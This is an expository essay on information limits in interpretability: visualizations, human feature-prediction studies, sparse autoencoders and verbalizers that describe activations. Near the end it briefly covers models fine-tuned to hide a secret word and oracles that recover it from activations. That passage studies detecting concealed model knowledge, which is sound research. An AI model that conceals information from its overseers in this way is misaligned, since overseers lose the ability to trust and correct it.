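Chen and Jänicke calculate how much information a line graph can show of 64 measurements, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the measurements are independent and all values are equally likely, each measurement carries 8 bits and the series carries 512. A plot 64 pixels wide and 256 pixels high has a row for every value, so it can show all 512 bits. On a plot only 64 pixels high, four neighboring values share each row, so the plot shows 6 bits per measurement, or 384 in total.

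The larger plot has 16,384 black or white pixels, which could hold 16,384 bits. The same measurements would fit in a grid of 64 × 8 squares, with one black or white square per bit, and an ideal reader gets 512 bits from either display. But Chen and Jänicke point out that a viewer can see in one step that the plot's line starts at 64, whereas reading that number from the squares takes eight steps and some mental arithmetic.

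A better scale can preserve some of the information that a small plot would otherwise lose. Suppose 50% of the measurements fall in the lowest quarter of the range, 25% in the second quarter, and 12.5% in each of the top two. The series carries 496 bits, and the small plot shows 368 of them if its rows are evenly spaced. If the common low values get more rows, much as on a logarithmic scale, the plot shows 384 bits, the most that 64 rows allow.

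The same arithmetic works for a network. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A 64 × 64 heatmap has one cell per activation. With 256 colors, each cell carries at most 8 bits, so the heatmap carries at most 32,768 bits. A viewer who can tell only eight shades apart gets at most 3 bits from each cell, or 12,288 bits in total, which is less than a fifth of the bits stored for the layer.

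These figures are upper limits. Real activations depend on one another and some values are much more common than others, so the layer's entropy is lower than 65,536 bits. The limits are also little help in judging whether a heatmap answers a particular question. If T is a yes-or-no fact, 1 bit is enough to settle it, but a heatmap with room for 12,288 bits may not include that bit. A color scale that uses most of its shades for common small activations shows more bits overall, but it's a poor choice if T depends on the sizes of the few largest activations.

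### How much a viewer can take in

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an estimate that the human retina sends roughly 10 million bits per second to the brain. At that rate, 12,288 bits would take about a thousandth of a second, so the eye isn't the bottleneck.

People act on information much more slowly than their senses take it in. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate total sensory input at around a billion bits per second and total behavioral output at around 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the second figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person resolves per second. For typing, this is the number of characters per second times the entropy of each character, so ten characters per second at 1 bit each would be 10 bits per second.

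At this rate, a person would need about 20 minutes to report the shade of every cell in the heatmap, even with only eight shades. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, which would cut the time to about five minutes. Answering one yes-or-no question about the heatmap would take a tenth of a second at the first rate, if the answer is obvious at a glance.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits per second because it seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person processes. But the rate for deliberate thought is the relevant one for someone studying a heatmap. The rate also measures behavior, so a viewer may notice more than it captures. Still, a viewer who has to act on a picture can use only a tiny part of it, and leaving out irrelevant detail may make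 the relevant part easier to find.

### When discarding information is a benefit

Chen and Golan turned this idea into a formula. They treat analysis as a series of steps, each of which turns one set of possible messages into another, such as data into a plot or a plot into a decision. For a step that turns X into Y,

benefit = H(X) − H(Y) − D(X′‖X)

The difference H(X) − H(Y) is the "alphabet compression", or how much the entropy falls. X′ is the viewer's impression of X after seeing only Y, and D measures how far the probabilities in that impression, p, are from the true ones, q:

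D(X′‖X) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Chen and Golan call this the "potential distortion". They divide the benefit by the step's cost, which could be energy, money or time.

Chen and Golan's example is an hour of share prices, with one price per minute and about 420 bits of entropy. An analyst looks for two features: whether the price is rising, falling or flat, and whether it is stable, uneven or volatile. With three options each, the features carry at most 3.17 bits. The analyst then decides to buy, sell or hold, a choice that carries at most 1.58 bits. Chen and Golan estimate that recognizing the features takes 5 seconds with a line graph and 300 seconds with a grid of binary digits. They estimate the benefit of the recognition step at about 415 bits for the graph and far less for the grid, because an untrained viewer's impression of the grid would be badly distorted. All these numbers are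 rough guesses for illustration.

The formula explains why throwing away more than 400 bits can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much a viewer learns. Suppose the data is one fair coin toss and the picture is blank. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. A viewer who knows the coin is fair imagines heads half the time and tails the other half, which matches the true probabilities, so the distortion is 0. The benefit is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible, even though I(T;Z) = 0, because the distortion term compares overall probabilities and not the viewer's guess with the actual toss.

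The distortion term also has no upper limit. In *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization*, Chen, Sbert and colleagues (2020) discuss a medical image in which part of an artery looks flat, although arteries are round. They suppose that such a surface has a 99.99% probability of being curved, while the image suggests 0.01%. The distortion is then 13.28 bits, although a question with two possible answers has at most 1 bit of entropy. It would fall to 3.11 bits for patients who put the probability of a curved surface at 70%, and to 0.05 bits for doctors who put it at 99%. Chen and colleagues treat this reduction as the value of each group's knowledge.

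The 13.28 bits measure how wrong someone would be if they took the image at face value. Such values aren't amounts of information about the artery. If the surface is curved with a probability of 99.99%, its entropy is only about 0.0015 bits, and neither an image nor a doctor can supply more information than that.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the distortion term with a bounded one, and compare eight candidates. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two sets of probabilities is from their average and never exceeds 1 bit. For the artery, it gives just under 1 bit for the image and 0.17 bits for the patients. Chen and Sbert (2022) also consider the square root of this divergence and a new measure of their own in *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization (Part I)*. Chen, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues (2022) examine case studies in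 *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization (Part II)*, covering medical-style images and metro maps, which are useful even though they heavily distort geography.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, which makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it doesn't solve the problem of the blank picture because it is also 0 for two identical sets of probabilities. Finding out whether people learn anything about T requires asking them about T and checking their answers.

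### Guessing what a unit responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate channels of Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images for one channel and then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made by the method in *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs that activated the channel most and least. In a third condition, participants saw no references.

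Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without. When each participant saw just one strongly activating image, scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

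The main experiment had only ten participants, though a second one with 23 replicated the result. The task was also designed to be easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes. Real reference images may also have had an advantage because they looked more like the test images, which were photographs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied a harder question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what causes a unit to activate, whereas in photographs a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face. If so, synthetic images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grayish square of average color over a different part, and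 were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants.

By Fano's inequality, the accuracy of the answers gives a minimum for how much information they contain about the correct choice, which is 1 bit in both experiments:

| Experiment and references | Correct answers | Minimum information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images | 82% | 0.32 bits |
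| Borowski and colleagues, photographs | 92% | 0.60 bits |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, no references | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic images | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, other references | 66–67% | 0.08–0.09 bits |

The other references were photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch. None of them produced significantly different results from the synthetic images, so the experiment gave no sign that synthetic images are especially helpful for causal understanding. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and found the same pattern.

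People who saw no references were right 60% of the time because they could use side information. Units often respond to the main object in a photograph, so a person can do better than chance by choosing the copy in which the square doesn't cover that object. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a newer way to synthesize images, and tested it on a similar task. In a pilot with one placement of the squares, people who saw no visualizations were right in 83% of trials, which left little room for any visualization to help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the main study, with 174 participants, in which the type of visualization significantly predicted correct choices. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as a kind of animal, so the result may not carry over to units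 deeper inside a network.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the original task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what a unit responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two image classifiers. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. For example, if those references show corn, the photograph of corn is probably wrong.

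Strictly speaking, this is still information about the unit, and the participants got it from the display. But someone can know that a unit isn't a corn detector and still know little about what it does detect. The effect also distorts comparisons between models. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 seemed easier to interpret, at 83% against 80%, but subtracting each model's baseline reverses the order.

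Colin and colleagues therefore stopped asking people to choose between two photographs. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for features from a model trained on labeled images and 71 for features from DINOv2, which was trained without labels. The correct locations were estimates from an attribution method, but a different method gave broadly the same ranking of models.

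The study covered six models and 377 participants. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had similarly found, using the older task, that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. People did better with features that were active in a small, compact part of the image.

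People also judged their own understanding poorly. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features came last on the clicking test and people's descriptions of them agreed least. A visualization may therefore feel revealing but give the viewer very little information about T.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

An accuracy of 82% could mean that the synthetic images lack some of the information people need, or that the information is there and people miss it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, have a way to separate these possibilities for experiments in which the researcher knows all the probabilities. They calculate four scores:

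| Score | Who decides, and from what |
|---|---|
| Baseline | An ideal decision-maker who knows only the overall probabilities |
| Benchmark | An ideal decision-maker who also sees the visualization |
| Behavioral score | The actual participants |
| Calibrated score | An ideal decision-maker who sees only the participants' answers |

A visualization can be worth at most the benchmark minus the baseline. In one example, a manager decides each night whether to salt a parking lot. The manager loses 100 points if the lot freezes unsalted and 10 points if it is salted but doesn't freeze. The mean forecast low is 5°C every night, but the uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which averages −7.96 points (the baseline). With a chart that shows the uncertainty, an ideal manager salts on the two riskier kinds of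 night and averages −5.69 points (the benchmark), so the chart is worth at most 2.27 points. A chart showing only the mean temperature is worth nothing here because the mean is the same every night.

The calibrated score shows where people go wrong. Suppose a viewer uses a red or blue square to tell whether two units differ, and scores 1 point for each correct answer. The baseline is ½ and the benchmark is 1. A viewer who has the colors backwards scores 0, but the calibrated score is 1 because anyone who knew about the mistake could reverse every answer. This viewer got the whole bit but misused it, which Wu and colleagues call optimization loss. A color-blind viewer who can't tell the colors apart and guesses scores ½, and the calibrated score is also ½ because nobody could do better from those guesses. Wu and colleagues call this belief loss, because the viewer never picked up the information.

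In one of two award-winning chart experiments analyzed with the method, people looked at predicted scores for a fantasy sports team and estimated how likely a new player was to improve the result. Their estimates scored little better than the baseline. After calibration, the estimates came much closer to the benchmark, so people had taken in much of what the charts showed but had trouble turning it into a number. Their decisions about whether to hire the player were nearly as good as their information allowed.

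In the other experiment, people used charts to decide when to leave for a bus. The original researchers reported that with one type of chart, half of all decisions earned at least 95% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at a chart and always left at the best fixed time would earn between 90% and 96% of that payoff, depending on the scenario. As with the hidden parts of photographs, a high score has to be compared with what people could do without the display.

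Guo and colleagues extended this approach to explanations of AI predictions and reanalyzed two earlier studies. In one, people used an AI system's predictions to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7.

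A random heatmap contains no information about whether a review is deceptive, so it must have changed how people used the review and the prediction they already had. Perhaps it made them read more carefully, or trust the AI more. The real heatmap did only 3 points better, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Without the random condition, readers could easily have credited the whole 10 points to information in the heatmap.

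In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues compared the information in the explanations with the information already in people's unaided answers. Most of the explanations added almost nothing, so even an ideal reader would have gained little by combining them with those answers. Researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by collecting unaided answers and making this comparison first. Such results are common. A meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that explanations didn't significantly improve the quality of decisions.

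### Whether perception adds information

A person looking at a picture is one more processing step. If R is the viewer's response and the viewer has no side information, then T → A → Z → R is a Markov chain for any picture drawn only from A, and

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;A)

If the viewer has side information K, their response can contain at most I(T;Z,K) bits about T, and the side-information bound limits that quantity. Seeing a pattern at a glance can therefore make information already in the picture or the viewer's memory usable, but it can't create new information.

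The experiments fit this account. In Borowski and colleagues' photograph condition, participants must have gotten the 0.60 bits from the display and their own knowledge together. People without references scored close to chance, so their knowledge of the two test photographs gave them little on its own. Participants did need to recognize things like fur and wheels, but the theorem's ideal reader has that general knowledge of the world too.

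Anyone with the weights and the two photographs could run the network and get the right answer every time, so these results don't show that a picture can outperform the network it came from. But a person can't run the network by hand, and 92% accuracy after a few seconds of looking is a large practical gain over 50%.

It remains unclear why synthetic images did worse than photographs. Nobody knows the full joint probabilities of channels, synthetic images and photographs, so the benchmark can't be calculated. A vision model's score could partly substitute for it. If the model scored 95% with the same synthetic images and no other knowledge of the channels, the images would have to contain information that people were missing. If it also scored 82%, the question would remain open, because a better reader might still score higher.

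## Explanation tools trained on the model

The features that Colin and colleagues showed to people came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model. Such a tool violates the fifth premise because its learned parameters, θ, depend on the model it explains.

### What training can add

If a developer fixes a tool before the model exists, θ has nothing to do with T. The tool is then an ordinary processing step, and I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;A). If the developer trains the tool on the model, θ takes the place of K in the side-information bound:

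I(T;Z,θ) ≤ I(T;A) + I(T;θ|A)

The last term is the information about T that θ provides to someone who already has the activation vector.

In the exclusive-or network, the last multiplier is −2 or +5 with equal probability. A tool could record the hidden activations and the output for all four inputs, then fit a formula that predicts the output from the hidden units. When a user supplies new activations, the tool draws a green border around each unit that raises the output and a red border around each unit that lowers it. These activations give 0 bits about the multiplier, but the second unit's border is red for −2 and green for +5, so the picture gives 1 bit.

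But when the model is known and T is a fact about a new input, θ doesn't depend on T, so the last term is zero and the picture can't reveal more about the input than the activations do. An input from the tool's training data is an exception, because θ may encode details of it.

The data processing inequality also limits what the tool can learn. If θ depends on the model only through the training activations A₁, …, Aₙ, then T → (A₁, …, Aₙ) → θ is a Markov chain, and θ can't contain more information about T than those activations do together. A tool trained only on the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network learns nothing about the last multiplier, so the tool with colored borders needed the network's outputs.

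### Program length

Unlike Shannon's version of the inequality, the version for program length depends on how big the tool is. Let K(x), with parentheses, be the length of the shortest program that prints x, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. (K alone still means side information.) For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

The shortest program that prints f(x) is no longer than the shortest program that prints x, plus a program for f, plus a fixed number of bits that run the second program on the output of the first. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sums this up as "transforming x does not increase its information content", but that is a fair summary only when f is short. If f contains an encyclopedia and prints it whatever x is, f(x) can be far more complex than x.

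Grünwald and Vitányi prove a similar bound on how much information a string x contains about another string y:

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + constant

The extra term is necessary because individual strings have no probabilities, so one can't assume that f is independent of y. The bound therefore has to allow for f containing y. *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that a randomized computation adds d bits of information about y with a probability of at most about 2^−d, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits.

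A color scale takes a few lines of code, so K(f) is small and nearly everything in a heatmap comes from the activations. Trained tools take many more bits to write down. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder had 73,728 dictionary entries, which gives it about 340 million parameters. At 16 bits per number, that is 5.4 billion bits, compared with 36,864 bits for one activation vector. A language model with 8 billion parameters that is used to describe activations would take up 128 billion bits. The inequality allows everything in its description to come from the tool.

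The file size is only an upper limit on what the tool contributes. Most of the file may have nothing to do with y, and K(f) may be far smaller than the file. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. Its weights take up megabytes, but a short program that reruns the training could reproduce them. To find out what a large tool contributes, one has to examine how it works and test it.

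### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation vector a by a matrix, adds constants, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

s = σ(W a + b)

The result, s, is the sparse code. It has one number for each entry in the dictionary, which is a list of vectors d₁, d₂, and so on. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the entries in the amounts given by the code, plus a constant vector b′:

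â = Σⱼ sⱼ dⱼ + b′

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize

E[ ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |sⱼ| ]

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes codes with many or large non-zero numbers. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. TopK designs keep only the k largest numbers in the code instead of using the second term.

The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network needs only two dictionary entries, (1, 0) and (2, 1), and this encoder:

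s₁ = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)
s₂ = max(0, h₂)

| Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Sparse code (s₁, s₂) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Neither input is on |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Exactly one input is on |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | Both inputs are on |

The reconstruction is exact, and each feature has a clear meaning. The encoder happens to contain the number −2, which is also the last multiplier in the original network. But the hidden activations would be the same if that multiplier were +5, so the same encoder would work just as well. The encoder's −2 is therefore not evidence about the multiplier.

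Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this objection to sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A tool that breaks down activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistical structure of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

After training, the code is a fixed function of the activation vector, so for anyone who has θ, it can't contain more information about T than the vector does. It usually contains less. One of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders used about 160 non-zero numbers per code, and its reconstruction explained 85% of the variance in the activations.

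*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives an approximate upper limit on the length of a code with L non-zero numbers, B bits per number and D dictionary entries:

L (B + log₂ D)

With L = 160, B = 16 and D = 73,728, this is about 5,100 bits, a seventh the size of the activation vector. However, the short code is useful only to someone who already has the dictionary, which takes 2.7 billion bits.

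Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries summarize activations from 500 million tokens of text, and a dashboard adds examples from a dataset. When a user looks up one activation vector and reads that feature 4,012 responds to legal terms, that vector shows only that the feature is active. The feature's meaning comes from other activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) notes that the Gemma Scope collection has 34 sparse autoencoders for one small model, one for each layer, because the learned features are tied to the activations used in training.

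### Do sparse codes help a classifier?

An ideal reader can't learn more about a new input from the sparse code than from the activations. A reader with few labeled examples might still do better with the code, just as Turgeman and Tirer's classifiers did better with an encoder trained on unlabeled images. If a dictionary's features match real concepts, a classifier should need only a few of them.

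In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and took the activation vector at the last token. They trained one set of classifiers directly on these vectors and another on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

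They then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They tested whether adding sparse-code classifiers to five kinds of classifier on raw activations would improve the final test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked a sparse-code classifier for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average score fell slightly. Adding them also made no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much more common than the other. Sparse codes didn't help in a direct comparison with wrong labels in the training data either.

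They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier obtained a result more favorable to sparse codes using features from every token instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse codes won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2%, but the raw-activation classifiers still used only the last token. Once those classifiers could also use every token, the sparse codes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

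Sparse codes did well in one case, on a standard dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse feature matched the vote much more often than a classifier trained on raw activations did, probably because the feature's direction came from unlabeled text, so the wrong labels couldn't distort it. The dictionary seems to have supplied useful information from outside the labeled data. The problem could also be found without it, since the ordinary classifier pointed to many of the mislabeled sentences too.

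Later work has mostly confirmed the overall result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the task and found identical average scores of 92.21 for sparse codes and raw activations. A slower method, which searches for the best code for each activation vector instead of using an encoder, scored 92.38. The encoder may therefore be part of the problem, but the gain is tiny. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found that a new design was only marginally better than older autoencoders on the 113 questions, although it did better on a smaller benchmark.

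*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures of autoencoder quality and found a version of the 113-question test the most reliable, which makes it less likely that noise is hiding a benefit. When the classifiers used five features, the test could distinguish two autoencoders whose accuracy differed by as little as 0.8 percentage points, though it still struggled to separate variants of the same design. Two of the other measures were much worse, and at some settings their scores fell as autoencoders trained longer.

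Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help a classifier only slightly, and nobody knows what a language model's true features are. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Classifiers trained on the raw activations detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The raw-activation classifiers learned from 2 million labeled examples, so the data processing inequality already gave reason to expect them to do at least as well. The gap suggests that the sparse codes had lost information or made it harder to use, even though the activations were sums of a few dictionary entries.

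### Readable features in random networks

People also value sparse autoencoders because their features are easy to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether readable labels show that a tool has found something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector in the trained models with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

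A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then judged, from the label alone, whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

An untrained network's activations still depend on the input text. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Labels for these features can be accurate because they describe the input. But if T is something the model learned in training, an untrained network's activations contain 0 bits about T, and so do any labels based on them. A high label score is therefore not enough to establish that a tool has revealed what a model learned.

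Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while most features in random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that average label scores fail to show whether sparse autoencoders have found what trained models have learned, not that the autoencoders miss it.

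Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the model trained and randomized part of the tool. In one version, they froze the dictionary at random vectors and trained only the rest. In another, each entry could move a limited distance from its random starting direction. A third version had a frozen random encoder. They report these comparisons with fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
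|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of classifiers on a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training the dictionary does add something, although the usual scores are a poor measure of how much. The version with limited movement did best on several of these measures, but its entries were far from purely random. Each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length could lie in a learned direction. With a completely frozen dictionary, the explained variance was only 0.58, and success at changing facts fell to about 0.6.

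Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

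### Features that survive retraining

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers that are independent of the model. A feature that appears with one set of starting numbers but not with others depends partly on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

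On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 45% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 8% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Labels of unstable features also often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while labels of stable features more often describe phrases or meanings. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds of features in 88 of 100 cases using only their labels. If that accuracy holds in general, Fano's inequality implies that a label contains at least 0.47 bits about whether its feature is stable.

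Unstable features can still carry information about the activations. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the region is a property of the activations, but each run divided it into features differently depending on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated Heap and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialized GPT-2. Its features again received high label scores, but they didn't reappear when the autoencoder was retrained with different seeds. Retraining therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random models that the label scores didn't. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders need much more data to find the same features reliably than to reconstruct activations well.

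A feature that appears in every training run may still give no information about how the model uses its activations. For the exclusive-or network, every run could produce an encoder containing −2 even if the last multiplier were +5.

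## Language models that describe activations

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which learns only from activations, a verbalizer has also learned from a vast amount of text, so its descriptions can contain true and relevant facts that didn't come from the activations.

### Three sources for one answer

Suppose the target (the model under study) processes the words "United States", and a researcher asks a verbalizer which currency the country uses. The verbalizer answers "the dollar". The target may have retrieved the currency, so that the answer was in its activations. But the activations may contain only the country's name, with the verbalizer adding the currency from what it learned in training. The verbalizer may also have produced a common currency without using the activations.

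Let X be the input text, W the target's weights and θ the verbalizer's parameters. The verbalizer computes its description Z from A and θ, so

I(T;Z|X,θ) ≤ I(T;A|X,θ) ≤ I(T;W|X,θ)

The first step is the data processing inequality, and the second holds because the input and the weights determine the activations. For someone who already has the input and the verbalizer, the activations can add only information that the target's weights contain. If T is the currency of the United States and the verbalizer's weights already contain it, all three quantities are zero. A good test of a verbalizer therefore needs a fact that depends on the target's weights and that the verbalizer's weights can't contain.

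### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing tests meet this condition. They studied Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts one of the target model's activation vectors into a copy of the model that has had no further training, while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions from every token's activations at one layer.

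Earlier researchers had tested these methods on six kinds of question, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the question and the input text but no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers on two language models:

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
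| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question, one for each layer where the researchers inserted the vector. LIT had no advantage over the baseline overall, though with Llama 3 it did significantly better on both kinds of question about athletes.

LIT didn't receive the input text, so it must have gotten information from the activations. To test whether the text alone was enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model that never received the activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for LIT at the same layer. When the text was reconstructed from a single vector, which is harder, accuracy fell to about 30%. Patchscopes, which also uses a single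 vector, scored 38% on average across layers but only about 10% at layer 15.

This shows that a high score on these questions can't rule out that verbalizers work by recovering the text, a process known as text inversion, but it doesn't prove that they work this way.

### Facts that only one model knows

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of people they had invented and interviews with them. They then gave the target prompts about these people and asked the verbalizer for details such as their country of origin and favorite food.

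In one version of the dataset, each person's facts matched the background suggested by their name. LIT identified the country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the baseline without activations. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the target trained on the shuffled facts, the verbalizers produced answers that matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. In a third version, both the people and the possible answers were made up. The target learned these facts, but both methods scored zero on every question.

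Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on made-up facts of the same kind. They also paired this verbalizer with an ordinary Llama 3 that had never learned them. Averaging their results over the six attributes gives:

| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizer scored no higher when the target model had learned the facts than when it hadn't. The verbalizer apparently identified the name and answered with facts it had learned itself. Some of its correct answers may also have been guesses, because the researchers limited each attribute to at most ten values when training it.

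A score of zero doesn't mean that the activations contain zero bits about the fact, because the verbalizer may be unable to read information they contain. But the activations may also contain little such information, since a model can store a fact in its weights without recalling it while it processes a name. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 in the setting where both models knew the facts.

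### Secrets recovered from fine-tuned models

*Activation Oracles* reports a more successful version of this test. The researchers trained verbalizers, which they call oracles, on about a million examples, all using activations from the original models. The examples were questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and requests for the text just before or after the activations. The researchers then applied the oracles to copies of those models that had been fine-tuned on new facts.

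Their version of the invented-people test used shuffled facts and a prompt that contained only a name. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the amount of oracle training made no clear difference. In another test, on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

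These scores are low, but the oracle's parameters were independent of the new facts, and the prompts didn't contain those facts. The oracle's above-chance accuracy must therefore come from information in the activations.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with its own secret word. All three processed identical text, but the same verbalizer produced a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was the same. If the three versions were equally likely and the answers always distinguished them, the answers would contain log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about which version was running, while the text contains 0.

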